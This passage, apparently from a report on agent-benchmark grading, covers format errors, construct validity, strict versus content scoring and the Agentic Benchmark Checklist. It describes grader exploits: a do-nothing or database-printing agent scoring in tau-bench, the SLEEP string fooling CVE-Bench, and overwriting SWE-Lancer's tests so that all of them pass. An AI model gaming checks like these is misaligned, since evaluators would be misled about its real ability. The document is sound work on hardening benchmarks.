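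That suggests the agents were often at fault, but the figure also covers other kinds of instruction, such as a requirement to solve the task in a certain way, so it is not a rate of format failures. Agents also hit an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in about 40% of the failed tasks across the three benchmarks. Some failures may have involved both problems.

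In AssistantBench, the benchmark's instructions conflicted with the scaffold's. Under the benchmark's instructions, agents had to return a blank string if they could not find the information. Under the scaffold's, they had to return an answer anyway and set a separate key to "false". Some models therefore used the answer field to explain why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered both accuracy and precision. Each instruction was clear on its own, so an audit of the benchmark's own prompt could have missed the conflict.

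Agents that corrected a tool error or a missed instruction during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Correcting the error probably helped, but agents that notice their mistakes may also be better at the rest of the task, so the comparison does not show how many failures better instruction-following would have prevented.

### Four rates with different denominators

*STAGE-Claw* tested 11 models on 40 everyday assistant tasks and counted a run as failed if it scored 60 or less out of 100. Of the failed runs, 75.0% had an invalid format, the highest of the four rates in the table.

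| Source | Runs counted | Problem counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, human labels | Failed runs on hard tasks | Wrong output schema, with content at least partly correct | About 4–9% |
| Mohl and colleagues, weighted estimate | All runs, passed or failed | Unclear or missing answer format | About 8% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Failed tasks on two benchmarks | Final answer violates any explicit instruction | Over 60% |
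| *STAGE-Claw* | Runs scoring 60 or less | Invalid format, whether or not the content is correct | 75.0% |

The first two figures are similar only by coincidence. A case where an agent satisfies an unclear instruction by luck would count only in the second row, and a case where it ignores a clear instruction would count only in the first.

The contrast between the first and last rows depends heavily on what counts as a format error. If an agent writes nonsense in broken JSON, *STAGE-Claw* can count that as an invalid format, but the Harbor label does not apply because none of the content is correct. The tasks also differ, since an assistant that must update several applications and files has many more chances to make a format error than one that must return a single number.

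The audit of WebArena-Lite found that about one in ten runs that the grader marked as failed had actually succeeded, but that figure includes grading errors unrelated to format.

### A common error that explains few failures

Invalid formats usually came with the tool failures that affected 95.4% of the failed runs in *STAGE-Claw*, such as missing calendar entries. Since the two percentages add up to more than 100%, at least

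75.0 + 95.4 − 100 = 70.4%

of these runs had both problems. At most 4.6% had an invalid format without a tool failure, and some of those may have had other faults. A single mistake might also account for both labels, for example if the calendar rejected a badly formatted entry and the entry was therefore missing.

A format error can be very common yet explain few failures. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts, of which 100 pass and 100 fail. The failures divide as follows.

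| Failed runs | Valid format | Invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong content | 25 | 70 |

An invalid format appears in 75% of the failures, but only five of those runs have correct content. Correcting every format error and regrading the outputs would turn 5% of the failures into passes and raise the overall pass rate from 50% to 52.5%.

Correcting only the content would make 25 runs pass. The remaining 70 need both repairs, so assigning each of them a single cause makes no sense. Counting labels shows which errors occur, but measuring how many runs each repair would make pass requires repairing the outputs and grading them again.

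Like the grading errors in CORE-Bench, format errors matter more as agents improve. If a stronger agent got the content right in all 200 attempts but made the same 75 format errors, format would cause all of its failures.

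## When a strict check is fair, and what to report

Since format errors matter more as agents improve, benchmark authors need a way to decide which errors should lower an agent's score. Educational testing has dealt with a similar problem for decades. If a mathematics exam consists of long word problems, a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly will get a low score, which reflects reading as well as mathematics. Testing specialists call the ability an exam is meant to measure the exam's construct. An exam has construct validity to the extent that its scores vary with that ability and not with something else.

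The psychologist Samuel Messick described the two main threats to validity in a 1995 article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. A test can cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend partly on something irrelevant. The irrelevant factor may make the test harder, as the reading does in the mathematics exam, or easier, as when a question's wording gives away the answer.

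Agent benchmarks have all of these problems. A grader that rejects a correct number because the key paired with it lacks a full stop makes the test harder for an irrelevant reason. CORE-Bench's questions about line colours were too easy because agents could guess the answers. WebArena's rewritten question about product reviews covers too little because an agent no longer has to work out what the main criticisms are.

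The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of test scores. A score can therefore be a good guide for one purpose and a poor one for another, as Claude Opus 5's BixBench3 score was.

### The argument against strict checks

The case against strict format checks has three premises:

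1. The benchmark's purpose is to measure an ability such as data analysis.
2. A format failure reflects something other than that ability.
3. Format failures change scores enough to mislead people about the ability.

If all three premises are true, the strict score is not a valid measure of the ability. But each premise is true of only some benchmarks.

Whether a strict check is fair depends on what the developers want to measure, and they do not always describe this consistently. The developers of *BixBench3* designed its tasks to resemble a scientist delegating work to an agent. The scientist would usually want the files in the requested form, so following the specification is part of the job. But the developers also interpret a score as the share of files with the right biological meaning, and column names are mostly irrelevant to that. Jiang and colleagues avoid this confusion in *Investor's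 Last Exam* by using the answer-based score for their main results, to separate the quality of financial reasoning from compliance with the submission format.

The second premise is weakest when an agent's output goes straight into other software. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 94 tasks, such as screening job applicants and choosing electronic components, from seven companies. It lists six types of failure that coding benchmarks miss. One is a reasonable analysis that scores poorly because its format is "incompatible with downstream consumption". For example, one task requires a purchase list with the ID, quantity and price of each component. Purchasing software could use that list, but not a paragraph recommending the same components.

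This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Lu, Xu and colleagues give no count of these format failures and describe none in detail. The benchmark's own graders gave the low scores, so the scores do not show that a company's software rejected the output. Their survey of 27 AI companies offers some indirect support. Fourteen companies reported that agents failed to follow instructions in complex situations, and 16 reported unstable or inconsistent output. But all 27 were affiliated with one startup accelerator, and neither problem is only about format.

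The reply also holds only if the agent knew the requirement. An agent that fails because it did not guess the name `get_annotation` has not shown that it follows instructions badly. Even when the requirement is clear, a zero can exaggerate the harm. A strict grader gives the same score to a table with misnamed columns, which a scientist could rename within minutes, and to a wrong analysis, which might take hours to repeat.

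Whether format failures mislead people depends on how unevenly they affect the agents. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, then

strict score = content score × share of correct answers in an acceptable form.

Suppose agent A gets 60% of tasks right and puts 95% of its correct answers in the required form. Agent B gets 66% right but puts only 80% of its correct answers in that form. Their strict scores are 57% and 53%, so A ranks first even though it got fewer tasks right. If both agents had put 80% of their correct answers in the required form, both would score lower than the share of tasks they got right, but B would rank first.

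The effect varies widely, as the uneven losses in *Investor's Last Exam* showed. Zhu and colleagues also cite work by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which a grader's hidden assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Benchmark authors can't tell in advance whether the third premise holds, so they need to grade the same outputs both ways.

### When a lenient grader passes an empty answer

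Another defence of strict checks is that lenient graders make mistakes too. The best-known example is in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Some customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these tasks as successful if the booking database stays the same.

Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks were of this kind. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. One based on o3-mini-high also scored 35%, according to Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

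An agent could raise this score to 40% by printing the whole database, because in another 2% of the airline tasks the reference answer was text copied from the database and the grader only checked whether the agent's output contained it. WebArena had a similar fault in its impossible tasks, where the model judge accepted an empty reply in place of "N/A".

A required answer format could have prevented some of these false positives. If τ-bench had required the agent to give a reason for each refusal, the silent agent would have failed. WebArena Verified similarly requires a specific error code.

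Leniency about form is fairly safe if the grader keeps all its checks on the content. For example, a grader that treats `Col-0` as `col0_tpm` can still compare every value in the column with the reference. The silent agent is a poor argument against accepting different column names, because it passed when the grader accepted an outcome without any evidence that the agent had done the work.

A grader can also require specific wording without checking that the agent completed the task. In one type of web attack in CVE-Bench, the agent makes the database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`, so it passed agents that included the command in a query even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised measured performance by 32.5%.

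### Four questions about a format requirement

The argument and the replies suggest four questions to ask about any format requirement:

- Did the task state it?
- Was there only one reasonable way to interpret it?
- Could the agent check its answer before grading?
- Does the intended use of the answer need it?

A requirement counts as stated if the agent could find it in the instructions or in files it could reasonably be expected to read. If the task did not state the requirement, the grader should accept any form a competent person might have chosen.

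An ambiguous requirement causes a similar problem, since the agent has to guess which meaning the task writer intended. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, describes reasonable answers that failed in WebArena because the instructions were vague. Its developers told their task writers to remove ambiguity from the tasks and the grading criteria.

Real work is often ambiguous, but a task can keep that ambiguity and still specify an exact answer format. Lu, Xu and colleagues deliberately kept some requirements vague, because removing every ambiguity would also remove much of what makes the work difficult. In one of their tasks, an agent reads 24 résumés and chooses six people to interview, partly on their "passion for cutting-edge technology". The agent has to decide what counts as passion, but the task requires it to write the six candidates' IDs as a Python list in a particular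 file.

Giving the agent a validator makes a score of zero for a format error easier to defend. A strict check can still be fair without one, especially if the agent has the full specification and can run code, because it can then write its own check. The agent can't do this for SWE-bench's hidden tests, because it doesn't know what the tests check.

A strict check can be fair to the agent and still measure something that nobody needs. The weight its score deserves therefore depends on the intended use, such as whether software or a person will read the answer.

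The table applies the questions to the main format requirements in the five benchmarks. For WebArena, it covers the original version.

| Benchmark and requirement | Stated? | One interpretation? | Checkable? | Needed for the intended use? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: exact questions as keys | Yes | Yes | Only with a scaffold that has a validator | Only for automatic grading | Yes, but it reveals little about reproducing research |
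| CORE-Bench: number of digits | Often not | No | No | Rarely to the last digit | No |
| WebArena: wording of text answers | Only in part | Often not | No | No, if a person reads the answer | Only where the answer has one standard form |
| BixBench3: column names | Yes | Yes, where the task gives names | The agent can write its own check | Yes for other software; mostly not for judging the biology | Yes, as a strict score |
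| *Investor's Last Exam*: submission fields | Yes | Probably | Yes, within three submissions | Yes for software; less so for a human reader | Yes, alongside a content score |
| SWE-bench Verified: names of new functions | Sometimes not | Not if unstated | No | Only if other code depends on the name | Not if unstated |

CORE-Bench appears twice because it has both fair and unfair requirements. WebArena Verified also has both, since it states its required fields but some of its error codes overlap.

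In SWE-bench, whether a strict check is fair also depends on the individual name. A patch that renames a function existing code calls will break the program, but only the original fix and its tests needed the name `get_annotation`.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Some unfairness will remain even in a careful benchmark, so authors also need to report how their grader can fail. The most detailed guidance is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues based on a survey of 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building benchmarks.

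The checklist separates two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The do-nothing agent's success violated the first condition, and rejecting a correct answer because of its format violates the second.

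The full version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 items: 20 on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. The outcome items depend on how the benchmark grades answers. Those most relevant to the form of an answer include the following:

- A text-matching grader should accept equivalent expressions and handle redundant words.
- The reference answer for a substring check should be complex enough that an agent can't guess it.
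- Developers should test a model judge's accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people.
- Developers should check that software tests are correct.
- If a grader extracts and matches a final answer, the task should specify the required format.

Benchmark developers should publish the evaluation code and at least part of the data. They should explain how the score relates to the ability they want to measure, describe how they looked for flaws, and estimate the effect of any that remain. They should also report statistical uncertainty and scores for people and for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. If τ-bench's results had included the 38% baseline, readers would have known that a score of 35% meant very little.

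Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven. None met every reporting criterion, and the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

The checklist has some gaps on formats. It has an item on specifying the format of extracted answers, but none on specifying the function names and messages that software tests require. No reporting item covers separate strict and content scores or a count of format failures, so a benchmark could meet all 13 reporting criteria without showing how much correct work its grader rejected because of its format.

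### Publishing two scores

Reporting both a strict score and a content score for the same outputs would fill much of this gap. Each score needs a precise definition, because "strict" can refer to much more than format.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three agents on 70 management consulting assignments. Each answer went through a set of pass/fail checks, about 15 on average. An expert also rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accuracy of the data, quality of the reasoning, relevance, correct execution, and format. The relaxed score gives equal weight to both parts:

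relaxed score = 0.5 × percentage of checks passed + 0.5 × (average rating ÷ 3) × 100.

The strict score equals the relaxed score unless any rating is zero, which makes the strict score zero. Suppose an answer passes 90% of its checks and gets 3 on four criteria but 0 on format. Its average rating is 2.4, so its relaxed score is 45 + 40 = 85, but its strict score is 0.

The next table gives the results. The last column is calculated from the difference between the two scores.

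| Agent | Strict score | Relaxed score | Answers with a zero rating, out of 70 | Answers with zero for format | Average relaxed score of answers with a zero rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.4 | 61.5 | 7 | 7 | about 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | 57.2 | 21 | 16 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 29 | 11 | about 28 |

The agents rank in the same order either way, but the gap between o3 and Claude shrinks from 22.9 points to 11.3. Most of Claude's affected answers did not fail on format alone. Claude received zero for data accuracy on 22 of the 29, so at most seven could have failed only because of format. The same reasoning gives at most five for Gemini. o3 had seven affected answers and seven zeros on each of the five criteria, so all seven answers must have scored zero on every criterion.

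The format criterion covers completeness, readability and professional tone as well as layout, so a zero does not necessarily mean the answer broke a stated format rule. *Investor's Last Exam* isolates the effect of submission much better, because submission is the only difference between its two scores.

Asthana and colleagues recommend the strict score for external reports, and both scores plus the share of zeroed answers for internal analysis. Outside readers also need both scores and that share, since half of the gap between o3 and Claude depends on the scoring rule.

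### Counting format failures

Two averages do not show what went wrong, so benchmark authors should also count format failures. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Accepted form, correct content | 52 |
| Accepted form, wrong content | 30 |
| Rejected form, correct content | 8 |
| Rejected form, wrong content | 6 |
| No answer | 4 |

The strict score is 52% and the content score is 60%. The eight answers that make up the difference are the format failures.

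Authors could then divide the eight cases by type. *BixBench3* provides a useful starting list by defining a format violation as a wrong filename, location, index column, required columns, data types or units. Authors should also record whether the task stated each requirement. If it did, the agent probably needs to follow instructions better or check its work; otherwise, the task or the grader needs to change.

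### Grader versions and old runs

Publishing the grader code lets other people find errors they would miss in a written description. GAIA's instructions, for example, don't indicate that the scorer splits "White; 5,876" into three parts. The code also needs a version number, which every published score should include. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena Verified for its experiments and cites deterministic graders and version-controlled data among the features that make the benchmark more stable for comparing agents.

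A benchmark can publish the code without giving the agent access to it during an evaluation. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the files in the archive without the password. It could replace every test with one that always passed and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

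When authors correct a grader, they should rescore old runs as well as new ones. Otherwise a newer agent may seem better only because it was scored by a more lenient grader. Rescoring requires stored outputs, and if these contain answers, future models might learn them during training. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard addresses this by providing encrypted records of runs and a script for decrypting them.

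Benchmark developers can rescore old outputs if they have changed only the grader or a reference answer. If they have changed the instructions, they need to run the agents again, because old outputs can't show whether an agent would have followed a requirement it never saw, such as rounding to three decimals. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein rescored after a correction to a reference answer and reran after a change to the questions.

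The correction should also apply to every system, unlike the hand correction of a single run on CORE-Bench's leaderboard. If old outputs no longer exist, authors can keep the old and new results in separate tables.

### Reviewing passes as well as failures

Many audits begin with the runs that an agent failed, since those are where developers notice something odd. But if reviewers look only at failures, they can turn a failure into a pass and never the reverse. The corrected score can only stay the same or rise, even if the grader also accepted many wrong answers. In full, the correction is

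corrected passes = original passes − wrong answers accepted + correct answers rejected.

A review of failures alone treats the middle term as zero. Suppose a grader passes 120 of 200 runs, a score of 60%. Reviewers check all 80 failures and find 16 correct answers, which raises the score to 68%. They then check a random sample of 30 passes and find that six, or 20%, are wrong. If that rate holds for all 120 passes, 24 are wrong, and the best estimate is

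120 − 24 + 16 = 112 passes, or 56%.

Reviewing only the failures moved the score in the wrong direction. The new estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 30 passes. Its 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the range includes the original 60% but not 68%.

This problem limits the audit of WebArena-Lite by Gan and colleagues. Across four settings, the original grader passed 192 runs, and reviewers reclassified 47 failures as passes. If about a quarter of the 192 passes were wrong, they would cancel out the wrong failures. No evidence shows that the rate was that high, but some passes may well have been wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that errors in WebArena's matching and its judge raise scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that custom graders like those used in WebArena passed some runs despite formatting errors or invented information.

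Choosing tasks can introduce the same bias as choosing runs. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Those tasks were useful for finding tests that reject correct patches, but poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones, because models tend to pass such tests. Dong and colleagues later found wrong patches by running stricter tests on patches that had passed.

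Some reviews have covered good scores as well as bad ones, including the expert ratings used to set the pass mark in *BixBench3* and Nadgir and colleagues' review of CORE-Bench.

Reviewers can apply the same standard of evidence to passes and failures. Gan and colleagues had their reviewers look first at the state of the website, then at screenshots, the result of the agent's actions and its final answer, and last at the agent's own notes. Ambiguous cases went to a second reviewer. Reviewers should also not know the grader's verdict, because it might influence their own. The sample should include passes from every agent, because a grader can accept more wrong answers from one agent than from another.
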